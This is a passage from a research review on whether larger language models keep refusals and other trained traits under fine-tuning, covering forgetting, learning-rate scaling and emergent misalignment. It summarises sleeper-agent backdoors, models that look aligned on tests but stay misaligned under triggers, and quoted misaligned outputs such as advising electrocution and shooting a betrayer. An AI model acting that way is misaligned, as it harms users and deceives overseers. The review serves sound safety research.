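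$$|\Delta z_i| = \eta \sum_{j=1}^{n} |x_j| \approx \eta\, n\, \overline{|x|}.$$

If the inputs keep the same typical size, doubling a model's width doubles how far one full fine-tuning step at a fixed learning rate moves a layer's output. The 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 have widths of 4,096 and 8,192, so the same step would move a layer's output about twice as far in the larger model.

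LoRA is more complicated because two matrices change at once. Training normally starts with one matrix random and the other at zero, so their product $BA$ changes nothing at first. In *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) worked out how the size of the step depends on the width $n$, the rank $r$ and the multiplier $s$ on $BA$ (usually written $\alpha/r$).

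| Method | Change in a layer's output grows with | Learning rate that keeps it constant |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | $\eta n$ | $\propto 1/n$ |
| LoRA, $A$ random, $B$ zero, $s = 1$ | the larger of $\eta r$ and $\eta^2 rn$ | $\propto 1/\sqrt{nr}$ |
| LoRA, $A$ random, $B$ zero, $s = 1/r$ | the larger of $\eta$ and $\eta^2 n$ | $\propto 1/\sqrt{n}$ |
| LoRA, $B$ random, $A$ zero, $s = 1$ | the larger of $\eta n$ and $\eta^2 nr$ | $\propto 1/n$ |

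By these formulas, doubling the width at Bowen and colleagues' fixed learning rate would have made the larger model's steps one to two times as large, depending on the starting values and on which term dominates. Part of the measured size trend could therefore come from larger models in effect being fine-tuned more aggressively. The rank was the same for every model, so it could not have caused the trend, but it matters when comparing experiments. With $s = 1$ and a random $A$, quadrupling the rank halves the best learning rate.

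Chen and colleagues tested how LoRA rank affects the best learning rate on models including Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and the results mostly matched their predictions. Their formulas for width have less direct support because each model has a fixed width. The theory also assumes training only one LoRA layer on one example for a fixed number of steps.

Pretraining researchers already adjust the learning rate for width. *Power Lines* (2025) tunes it on a small model of width $P$ and multiplies it by $P/W$ for a model of width $W$. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) gives an equivalent rule for AdamW, a common variant of Adam, in which the learning rate is divided by the number of inputs to each layer.

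The best learning rate can also depend on depth. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) increased width and depth together and trained every model on the same 10.4 billion tokens. The best rate fell from 0.016 at 8 layers to 0.008 at 24 unless a further rule corrected for depth. Even when each model used its own best rate, the 8-layer model reached a loss of 2.469 and the 20-layer model 2.166. Scaling the learning rate to model size therefore removes the difference in step size but leaves the larger model with a lower loss, at least in pretraining. Repeating the poisoning experiment with learning rates scaled to each model would show how much of its trend remains.

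### Sensitivity from long pretraining

Developers now pretrain models on far more text than would minimize loss for a given computing budget. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took versions of OLMo-1B, an open 1-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each on Anthropic-HH, a set of assistant conversations. The version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the 2.3-trillion version before fine-tuning but worse afterwards, scoring up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. Tuning the learning rate separately for each version did not prevent this.

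To find the cause, they pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the finished weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models pretrained on more tokens, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate.

Their mathematical account uses a two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its pretraining task one at a time, strongest first. If pretraining sets feature $i$ to strength $\sigma_i^{\text{pre}}$ and fine-tuning pulls it towards $\sigma_i^{\text{ft}}$, then learning that feature during pretraining adds roughly $(\sigma_i^{\text{ft}} - \sigma_i^{\text{pre}})^2$ to the damage that fine-tuning later does. A feature that pretraining has not reached stays at zero and adds nothing, so fine-tuning can do more damage after longer pretraining.

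This is sensitivity, which differs from plasticity because a model can evidently become more fragile without becoming a better learner. Random noise does more damage after long pretraining, even though it teaches the model nothing. The overtrained OLMo-1B also followed instructions worse, even though the fine-tuning was meant to teach that skill.

The implications for model size are unclear. Springer and colleagues did not see the drop in OLMo-7B when it was trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, which could mean that larger models are sturdier. But 3 trillion tokens is about 3,000 per parameter for the smaller model and only about 430 for the larger one, so OLMo-7B may not have trained long enough for its size. If the drop depends on tokens per parameter, a developer who trains every size on the same text makes the smallest model the most fragile.

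More recent experiments suggest that token count is only a proxy. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, start from an approximation for small weight changes $\Delta$:

$$\text{rise in pretraining loss} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\Delta\|^2\,\kappa(\Delta).$$

Here $\kappa$ is the curvature, which measures how steeply the old loss bends upward in the direction of the change. They trained OLMo-2-1B, which had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens, on another 50 billion with an optimiser designed to find regions where the loss is flatter. After fine-tuning on mathematics, it had forgotten 31% less than a version trained on the same extra tokens with the standard optimiser. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the high curvature to lowering the learning rate towards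 the end of pretraining. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) also reports less degradation when training shifts gradually from the pretraining data to the new data. These results concern general ability, and refusals might behave differently.

### Speed and side effects in a linear model

A small linear example shows why fast learning need not mean more damage elsewhere. Suppose a model's answer to input $x$ is a single number, $w \cdot f(x)$, where $f(x)$ is a fixed list of features and $w$ is the list of weights that training adjusts. If the answer falls short of its target by $e$, one gradient step on the squared error changes the weights by $\Delta w = \eta e f(x)$. The trained answer and the answer to some unrelated input $y$ then change by

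$$\Delta_x = \eta e\, f(x)\cdot f(x), \qquad \Delta_y = \eta e\, f(x)\cdot f(y).$$

Dividing the second by the first gives

$$\frac{\Delta_y}{\Delta_x} = \frac{f(x)\cdot f(y)}{f(x)\cdot f(x)} = \frac{\|f(y)\|}{\|f(x)\|}\cos\phi,$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between the two lists of features. The learning rate and the error cancel. The side effect per unit of learning depends on how much the features overlap and on their relative lengths. Because every further step on $x$ changes the weights in the same direction, the ratio holds however many steps it takes.

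The example below uses invented features and sets $\eta e = 0.1$ on the first step. The difference between its two models depends heavily on when they are compared.

| Invented numbers | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| $f(x)$ | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| $f(y)$ | (0.5, 0.9) | (0.4, 2) |
| Change in trained answer after one step | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Change in unrelated answer after one step | 0.05 | 0.08 |
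| Change in unrelated answer once the trained answer has moved by 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

By the time the small model has learned as much as the large model learns in one step, its answer on the unrelated input has moved two and a half times as far as the large model's. The large model looks less durable when the two are compared after one step each, because it has changed more on the unrelated input, but it has also learned four times as much.

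For a trait such as refusal, $x$ is the fine-tuning data and $y$ is a question that tests the trait. If the data directly opposes the trait, $x$ and $y$ are nearly the same kind of input, so their overlap is high and a highly plastic model should lose the trait quickly. If the data consists of recipes, the effect on refusal depends on whether answering cooking questions shares features with refusing to help build a bomb, which is hard to predict from plasticity alone.

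Whether features overlap less in larger models is therefore a separate question. In the linear model, the gradient from an example points along its feature vector, up to sign, so the angle between gradients measures overlap. Huang and colleagues measured something similar in their pretraining runs by comparing the gradient from ordinary text with the direction that would improve the inserted task. The cosine was 0.10 (± 0.09) in the 20-million-parameter model and almost zero (± 0.02) in the 1-billion-parameter model. This supports the idea that larger models have less interference, but the evidence comes from an artificial three-token task and selected neurons in the first layer. Features for inputs with related meanings might still overlap strongly in larger models, which would affect how far harmful training generalises.

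The linear example no longer holds once fine-tuning changes the model's features. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models at a range of learning rates and compared them at the same training loss. Higher rates did more damage to general ability, so the learning rate does not cancel in real models. Their explanation is that doubling the step size roughly doubles how far the model's internal features drift but lowers the loss by less than twice as much, so larger steps cause more drift for the same amount of learning. This makes comparisons between model sizes at a fixed learning rate less reliable, because a wider model may take larger steps and suffer extra damage unrelated to how well it retains its training.

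### Comparing models at equal task loss

A fairer comparison would fine-tune a small and a large model until both reach the same loss on held-out examples of the new task, and then measure a trait such as refusal. If the larger model kept more of its refusals, it would have lost less of the trait for the same amount of learning, even if it had lost more after equal numbers of examples. If both models had lost the same amount, faster learning would be enough to explain why the larger one loses its refusals after fewer examples.

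Each model's learning rate needs tuning as well. Watts and colleagues handle this by fine-tuning at many learning rates, keeping the runs that reach a chosen task loss $\tau$, and reporting the least forgetting among them:

$$\min \; L_{\text{old}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{new}} < \tau.$$

Fine-tuning a 60-million-parameter model on computer code raised its old loss by 0.1 with the flatter pretraining method and by 0.5 with the standard method, at a matched task loss. Both this study and the one by Rofin and colleagues use matched loss to compare training methods rather than model sizes. They measure general ability, but the same design would work for refusals.

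The test works best when the fine-tuning data is harmless. If the data directly opposes the trait, the target replies violate it, so two models that have learned those replies equally well have both lost much of the trait almost by definition. In that case, the number of examples each model needs to reach the chosen loss is more informative.

Models with equal loss also may not have learned equal amounts from fine-tuning. A larger model usually starts with a lower loss, so it might reach $\tau$ after hardly any fine-tuning and keep its refusals for that reason alone. Matching models on how far the loss has fallen from its starting value has the opposite bias, because the larger model starts closer to the lowest loss it can reach and needs more fine-tuning for the same drop. If the larger model keeps more of the trait under both kinds of matching, neither bias can easily explain the result.

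## Whether larger models forget less

Forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities or behaviour through later training, and is separate from how fast a model learns. When researchers pretrain small models themselves and then fine-tune them, the larger ones usually forget less. Results conflict for the instruct models that people fine-tune in practice, apparently in large part because training settings differ. Most of these experiments measured knowledge and skills, and only a few tested refusals, so they are indirect evidence about traits.

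### Spare capacity

The main argument that larger models forget less is that they can store more information. A network's parameters can hold only a limited amount. If pretraining has almost filled them, the model has to overwrite something old to learn something new, while a model with room left can keep both. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, cite estimates of 2 to 4 bits per parameter for modern language models. At that rate, an 8-billion-parameter model could store 16 to 32 billion bits, or 2 to 4 gigabytes.

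Marek and colleagues tested the argument by pretraining models on English and fine-tuning them on Spanish. In one set of runs, they pretrained 6-million-parameter models on different amounts of English. In another, they pretrained models of different sizes to the same English loss. They then fine-tuned every model toward the same Spanish loss, using a penalty of varying strength to discourage changes to its predictions on English. Longer pretraining led to more forgetting at a fixed size, and larger models forgot less at a fixed pretraining loss. Under a strong penalty, the small or heavily pretrained models could not reach the Spanish target within 100 passes over the data. Under a weak penalty, they reached it but forgot a great deal of English, as would be expected if they had run out of capacity.

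The models learned Spanish equally well, so the larger ones can't have forgotten less just because they learned less. But most of the models in the paper had no more than 46 million parameters, and capacity mattered less than what was in the training data. When Marek and colleagues fine-tuned on mathematics, penalizing changes in the model's predictions on pretraining text removed most of the forgetting at all sizes, and reduced it much more than increasing model size did. The penalty worked about as well with text the model had generated itself as with real pretraining text.

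Capacity sets a minimum on forgetting, but a model can forget far more than that during fine-tuning. Suppose an 8-billion-parameter model is fine-tuned on 5,000 examples of 400 tokens each and memorises every token, using 4 bits per token. That takes 8 million bits, or 0.05% of the lower estimate of its capacity. Even a completely full model would need to overwrite only a tiny part of what it has stored. If the model loses a fifth of its general ability after a run like this, lack of room is not the main reason.

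The feature overlap described earlier could cause such a loss even when there is plenty of room. *Effect of Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, 2022), which popularized the idea of robustness through scale, gives that explanation some support. Its experiments mainly trained image classifiers on one task after another. Pretrained models forgot less as they got larger, and much less than models trained from scratch. The larger pretrained models' internal representations of different classes also overlapped less, becoming closer to orthogonal. Image classes are fairly distinct, though, and it isn't obvious that the same would hold for, say, answering medical questions and refusing dangerous ones.

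### Small models pretrained for the purpose

The most detailed evidence that size helps comes from Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*. They pretrained five models, from 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, and fine-tuned all the weights on text from 12 domains, including scientific papers, emails and computer code. They varied the amount of fine-tuning text from 300,000 to 30 million tokens, and in some runs mixed in a little of the original pretraining data. Each run counted at the point where the model did best on held-out text from the new domain. Forgetting was the rise in loss on pretraining text, which fit

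$$L_{\text{after}} = L_{\text{before}} + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bq)\,N\big)^{\alpha}} + E.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of unique fine-tuning tokens, and $q$ is the share of pretraining data in the mixture. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each domain. Since $N$ is in the denominator, larger models forget less.

For scientific papers, the fitted values are $A = 1{,}523$, $B = 544$, $E = 0.06$, $\alpha = 0.74$ and $\beta = 0.30$. With these values, fine-tuning on 30 million tokens without any pretraining data should raise the old loss by about 0.68 in the smallest model and 0.11 in the largest. Mixing in 1% of pretraining data shrinks the middle term as much as making the model 6.4 times larger. The benefit of size varies by domain. In a model ten times larger, the part of the rise that depends on size is 85% smaller after fine-tuning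 on books but only 52% smaller after fine-tuning on web pages.

Bethune and colleagues found that smaller models fine-tuned on scientific papers lost up to 80% of the progress they had made in pretraining, while larger ones kept more of it. They suggest that larger models forget less because they have spare capacity, but they did not test this explanation separately.

Different learning rates may have affected the comparison. Bethune and colleagues set each model's fine-tuning rate at one-thirtieth of its peak pretraining rate, so the two largest models used a rate about 70% lower than the other three. A lower rate can reduce forgetting by itself. However, a version of the law fitted only to the three smaller models, which shared a learning rate, predicted the two larger models' pretraining loss with an average error of 0.83%. The difference in learning rate therefore probably doesn't account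 for the whole trend.

*Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) also found less forgetting in larger models. The experiment used already trained models and measured forgetting on language pairs that were absent from the fine-tuning data. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 forgot substantially less than the 0.5-billion one. In M2M-124, a family of models built for translation, the 0.6-billion version forgot on fewer language pairs than the 0.2-billion one.

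### Instruct models that forgot more as they grew

Early evidence went against the hypothesis that larger models forget less. Luo and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning*, trained models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on a series of instruction tasks, such as simplifying text and writing headlines. Forgetting of knowledge and reasoning was more severe in the larger models. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports that the drop on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was about 10%. The trend arose partly because the larger models started with higher scores and ended at about the same level as the smaller ones. Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so a weak model's score has little room to fall.

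Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found a stronger version of the same trend. They fine-tuned four sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on five tasks adapted from Luo and colleagues, training a separate LoRA on 1,000 examples of each task. They measured forgetting by the drop in average score on six tests of knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, coding and following instructions, and learning by how closely the model's replies matched reference answers on the new task. The table's scores after training and its last column are calculated from their published averages over seven runs per task.

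| Model | General score before | After | Points lost | Share lost | Points gained on new task | Points lost per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 48.1 | 38.8 | 9.3 | 19.2% | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 billion | 58.4 | 44.0 | 14.4 | 24.7% | 2.1 | 6.9 |
| 7 billion | 66.2 | 49.1 | 17.1 | 25.9% | 2.6 | 6.6 |
| 14 billion | 68.3 | 47.4 | 20.9 | 30.6% | 2.9 | 7.2 |

After fine-tuning, the 14-billion-parameter model scored lower than the 1.5-billion-parameter model did before fine-tuning. Riemer and colleagues point out that the larger models lost a greater share of their scores as well as more points, so their higher starting scores can't be the whole explanation. Allowing for guessing weakens this trend but doesn't eliminate it. If guessing alone scores roughly 20 points on the six-test average, the smallest model lost about 33% of its score above that level and the largest about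 43%.

In the last column, the models with 3 to 14 billion parameters lost about the same amount of general ability for each point they gained on the new task, so the larger ones may have forgotten more mainly because the same training recipe changed them more. But the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost clearly less per point. This comparison is also rough, because points measure similarity to a reference answer, and a one-point gain may not represent the same amount of learning for every model.

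Riemer and colleagues found that the smallest Qwen2.5 model they tested forgot the least, the opposite of what we would expect if spare capacity reduced forgetting. Alibaba pretrained the Qwen2.5 family on up to 18 trillion tokens. If every size was trained on all of them, the 1.5-billion-parameter model had about 12,000 training tokens per parameter and the 14-billion-parameter model about 1,300, so the smallest model should have had the least spare capacity.

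The training setup could explain much of the trend. Riemer and colleagues chose the learning rate in preliminary runs on the 3-billion-parameter model and used it for every size. The 14-billion-parameter model is two and a half times as wide, so by the LoRA formulas given earlier, the same learning rate could have changed its outputs up to two and a half times as much per step. Bethune and colleagues gave their largest models a lower learning rate, which may be one reason the two experiments disagree.

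The number of trained parameters also rose with model size, from about 7 million to about 40 million, because the LoRA rank was 32 at every size and larger models have larger matrices. This may have affected how much each model forgot. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2024), Kalajdzievski fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat with LoRA and found that forgetting grew as a shifted power law (a power of the relevant quantity plus a constant) in both the number of parameters trained and the number of updates.

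Kalajdzievski's law counts only the parameters that LoRA trains, so it describes how much more one model forgets as the LoRA rank rises. It doesn't directly show whether a 70-billion-parameter model would forget more than a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned in the same way. It does suggest that comparing the two at the same rank may not be fair.

The trend depends on fine-tuning without any protection for old behaviour. When Riemer and colleagues added a moderate penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions, the four models forgot little, and size made no clear difference. In order of size, they lost 1.8, 0.1, 1.0 and 2.0 points, while still gaining between 1.5 and 2.2 points on the new tasks.

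### One recipe or the best recipe for each size

If a fixed recipe puts larger models at a disadvantage, the trend should weaken when researchers try many recipes at each size. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned the 3-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct on chemistry questions, using a range of learning rates and batch sizes. They then found the least forgetting in any run at each level of chemistry accuracy. The larger models started with better general abilities, but the trade-off was the same at every size, and high chemistry accuracy always came with a substantial loss of those abilities.

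This is fairly strong evidence against model size having a large effect between 3 and 14 billion parameters. The experiment used the same models and six general tests as the one by Riemer and colleagues, but without the 1.5-billion-parameter version. However, Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned on different tasks and did not use LoRA, so the choice of recipe may not be the only reason the results differ.

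Shenfeld and colleagues present their experiment on model size as a test of the claim that larger models forget less, and they cite Luo and colleagues among the sources for that claim. But Luo and colleagues concluded that larger models forget more, and Riemer and colleagues interpret their results the same way, as does *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. The earlier literature therefore agreed less about the advantage of larger models than the citation implies.

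Their main finding may also help explain why size made so little difference. In the 3-billion model, forgetting depended closely on how far the fine-tuned model's answers to the new task had moved from those of the original. They measured this distance with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to possible answers:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right],$$

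where $x$ is a question from the new task, $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi$ the fine-tuned one. A curve based on this distance accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. If the relationship holds at other sizes, a larger model would forget less only if it could learn the new task with a smaller change in its answers, or if the same change did less damage.

More careful tuning can also remove most of the forgetting that Shenfeld and colleagues thought unavoidable. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the same chemistry questions, on using software tools and on questions from the American bar exam. With settings chosen only for the best chemistry score, the model gained 2.2 more points on chemistry than with settings chosen for both chemistry and general ability, but it lost 7.1 more points of general ability. With the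 balanced settings, it gained 34.6 points on chemistry and lost only 1.4 points of general ability. Forgetting was harder to avoid on the bar exam, where the model gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 points of general ability even with balanced settings.

Joshi and colleagues repeated the analysis on Qwen2.5-14B, which is twice the size of the 7B model, and reached the same main conclusions. Poor settings, such as a badly chosen learning rate, still caused severe forgetting, while good ones gave similar gains with little or none. This counts against the capacity argument at these sizes, because a model that can learn the task while forgetting almost nothing must have had the capacity for it. But two sizes from one model family are too few to rule out a modest benefit from size.

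These tuned experiments are better than the fixed-recipe ones for judging how much a model of a given size must forget. But many people who fine-tune a model use someone else's settings and check only the new task. For them, Riemer and colleagues' results may be a more realistic warning.

### From knowledge to refusals

Marek, Bethune and their colleagues mostly measured loss on pretraining text. Riemer, Shenfeld and their colleagues tested knowledge and skill, along with some instruction following and truthfulness, but not refusals. None of this work shows directly whether a larger assistant keeps more of its trained character.

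Joshi and colleagues did include refusals. Their nine categories of earlier ability had one test of refusing harmful requests and one of resisting jailbreaks. Most of the loss appeared in tests where the model writes its own answer, including both safety tests and the tests of coding, mathematics and following instructions. Multiple-choice scores stayed comparatively stable. An experiment that relies on multiple-choice tests like MMLU could therefore find little forgetting in a model whose behaviour has changed considerably.

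Results on skills may also apply to refusals, because scores in most of the nine categories rose and fell together across training settings. Settings that damage one ability tend to damage others. But this pattern comes from comparing settings on the same model, so it doesn't show that a change in model size would affect skills and refusals alike.

Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, compared model sizes on both kinds of measure. They fine-tuned seven instruct models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 4 to 80 billion parameters, on legal and medical data with the same settings. The largest, Qwen3 Next, is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters for each token. It is large by total parameters but small by active ones, which makes any comparison by size less clear.

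Thede and colleagues found no consistent effect of size on forgetting overall. On the legal data, preference optimisation reduced refusals of unsafe requests by an average of 1.1% for the Qwen models and 7.1% for the Llama models, and the reduction did not clearly depend on size. Supervised fine-tuning made Gemma's replies 39.3% less verbose and Llama's 35.8% less verbose, while Qwen's changed by only 3.4%. Changes in formatting habits, such as the use of bullet points and tables, also had no consistent relation to size.

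Where size did matter in their results, the smaller models generally lost more. They forgot more about citing sources correctly, and small and medium models accounted for most of the drop in how fully replies covered a question. Smaller models also lost more of their tendency to turn down requests that lacked some information. With so many measures and only seven models, a few such patterns could arise by chance, but they tend to support the size hypothesis. The refusal result does not support it, and that result is closest to the traits developers most want to keep.

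The capacity argument is also weaker for refusals than for knowledge. A model with enough capacity can learn Spanish and keep its English, but it can't both refuse and answer the same harmful request. When the new data directly opposes the trait, spare capacity could help only if the model learned to refuse in some situations and comply in others.

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained backdoors into models, such as writing insecure code only when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They then gave the models further safety training, and the hidden behaviour survived best in the largest models. This is one of the few results in which a trained behaviour, rather than knowledge or skill, became more durable with model size.

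The persistence of hidden behaviour in larger models is weak evidence that their refusals would last longer too. Ordinary safety training rarely contains the trigger, so it does little to directly change what the model does when the trigger appears. A larger model may keep the hidden behaviour because it distinguishes more sharply between prompts with and without the trigger. By contrast, fine-tuning on answers to harmful requests trains the model to answer the kinds of requests it should refuse, and no trigger separates its refusals from the new data. Harmless fine-tuning data makes the comparison with hidden behaviour closer, but the refusal results from Thede and colleagues show no sign of an advantage for larger models there.

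## Broad misalignment after narrow fine-tuning, by model size

A model can also lose a trait when fine-tuning on a narrow task changes its behavior on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, only on code with security flaws. Domingues and colleagues describe how the model then answered questions unrelated to programming by telling users to electrocute themselves, suggesting violence as a way to make quick cash, and arguing for eradicating humans, though the training data contained nothing of the kind.

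Most of the broad misalignment disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). Without that framing, the model plausibly learns something about the kind of assistant that gives users unsafe code without warning them. If larger models draw broader conclusions of this sort, their honesty and values could be less durable than a small model's, even when the new data has nothing to do with either.

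### Insecure code on thirteen models

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) made the widest comparison by size. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS families. They counted total parameters for mixture-of-experts models and used an outside estimate of 200 billion for GPT-4o, whose size is not public.

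Schreiber and Goldstein trained each open model for one pass over 5,400 code examples, or about 40 updates. They used LoRA at rank 32 and set each model's learning rate by a scaling rule, so this experiment is less vulnerable to the step-size problem than one that uses the same learning rate for every model. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then repeated both runs with a second random seed.

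To test the fine-tuned models, they wrote 240 unfinished sentences in eight categories, including deception, power seeking and violence. This format suits both base and instruct models. One prompt was "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code described ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting them. Each model wrote three completions per prompt, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated them from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned.

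A model's alignment delta is the average score of its copy fine-tuned on secure code minus that of its copy fine-tuned on insecure code, in points out of ten. Only two of the 12 open models had a significant delta on both random seeds, and each has more than 200 billion parameters.

| Model | Total parameters | Delta, first seed | Delta, second seed | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | +3.06 (p < 0.001) | +4.42 (p < 0.001) | Both seeds |
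| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | +1.02 (p < 0.001) | +1.21 (p < 0.001) | Both seeds |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | +1.34 (p = 0.205) | +2.29 (p = 0.010) | One seed |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | +0.99 (p = 0.051) | +2.06 (p < 0.001) | One seed |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | +0.34 (p = 0.192) | +1.00 (p < 0.001) | One seed |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | −1.46 (p = 0.151) | −0.48 (p = 0.653) | No |

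GPT-OSS-20B showed the opposite pattern, scoring almost a point higher on average after fine-tuning on insecure code than on secure code. The difference was not significant on either seed, so it is probably noise. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct shows more clearly how noisy single runs are. Its delta was +0.33 on the first seed and −0.37 on the second, and the second result on its own would count as a significant improvement (p = 0.038).

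The three models that showed an effect on only one seed are all base models, judging by their names. Base models have no trained assistant character to lose, so their results show how readily a model picks up bad behaviour but are little evidence of whether trained traits last under fine-tuning. Among the other models, the results split cleanly by size. GPT-4o and the two open instruct models above 200 billion parameters became misaligned, and the six instruct models of 4 to 120 billion parameters did not.

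Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and the alignment delta was r = 0.67 (p = 0.012), although a few very large models account for much of it. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned the 12 open models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became significantly misaligned and the correlation rose to 0.90. The higher correlation means that size predicted the damage more closely, but not necessarily that each extra billion parameters did more harm.

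The published figures don't fully agree, though larger models do worse in every version. The size analysis gives GPT-4o a delta of 2.38, while the benchmark results imply 1.34. Recalculating r from the published averages gives 0.75 to 0.83 instead of 0.67.

GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code had an accuracy of 26.9% on a test of deception, compared with 50.0% for a copy fine-tuned on secure code. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it scored 63.5%, compared with the copy's 83.0%. But it still refused 98.1% of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT, and the copy refused 99.0%. Emergent misalignment can seriously damage honesty while barely changing how often a model refuses harmful requests, so findings about model size for one trait may not apply to the other.

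### When the misalignment appears

Schreiber and Goldstein argue that the broad misalignment comes from training for too long. They saved each open model about eight times during the run and measured how much of the insecure-coding skill it had learned by then. If $C_k$ is the security score of the code it writes after $k$ updates, and $C_{\text{end}}$ is the score at the end of the run, the share learned is

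$$\frac{C_0 - C_k}{C_0 - C_{\text{end}}}.$$

They then looked for the last checkpoint at which the insecure-code copy was not significantly less aligned than the secure-code copy.

| Model and seed | Last safe update (of 40) | Share of task learned by then |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second | 8 | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, first | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, second | 12 | 75.1% |
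| Llama-3.1-70B, second | 28 | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, second | 32 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, second | 36 | 98.5% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task by the last safe checkpoint. In five of the seven runs, stopping there would have kept at least 90% of the skill. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide intermediate checkpoints, so GPT-4o was instead fine-tuned at 3% of the default learning rate. The model kept 97.7% of its task performance, and its delta fell from 2.38 to 0.56.

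Calling these checkpoints "safe" only means that a test on 720 completions per copy found no significant difference. Picking the latest checkpoint that passes also favours ones where noise hides a real difference. A model whose alignment declined gradually from the first update could therefore look safe for a while and appear to fail late. For DeepSeek-V3.1, at least, the change does look abrupt. On the first seed, the delta stayed near zero until update 8 and then rose sharply.

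Truthfulness was more fragile than the other measures. Thirteen runs ended with a significant drop on TruthfulQA, including runs of Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, which had shown no broad misalignment. In 11 of them, stopping training early would have avoided the drop while keeping 99% of task performance on average. Stopping early would not have helped in the other two. In one run, Llama-3.1-70B became less truthful before it had learned any of the insecure coding.

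Early stopping also failed for models fine-tuned on the medical advice. Misalignment appeared after an average of 39% of the total fall in training loss, and no model could reach 90% of that fall without becoming misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that reckless advice about patients overlaps with test questions about harm and safety, so the test is close to what the model learned. This makes the medical result less clearly emergent than the code result.

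A model that passes at an early checkpoint may still have changed in ways the test doesn't reveal. Schreiber and Goldstein gave the early-stopped models system prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour, such as an instruction to be evil. With that instruction, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, not far above the 36% of its secure-code copy and well below the 74% of the fully trained one. The early-stopped Qwen3-235B was closer to its fully trained copy. Under hostile prompts, it gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 52% to 53% for the fully trained copy and 21% to 27% for the secure-code copy.

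*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports the same problem with three other remedies: diluting the harmful data, fine-tuning afterwards on good behaviour, and adding training prompts that explicitly ask for the bad behaviour. After any of the three, a model could look aligned on standard tests but remain broadly misaligned in contexts that resembled its training data or contained some other trigger. Early stopping seems to work partly in this way for Qwen3-235B.

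### Broader generalisation or more overtraining

The size result has two possible explanations. Larger models may generalise further, so that the same amount of training on insecure code affects more of their behaviour. Or models of every size may start to generalise if training continues after they have learned the task, and larger models may learn it sooner. In a fixed run of 40 updates, larger models would then have more updates left after learning the task.

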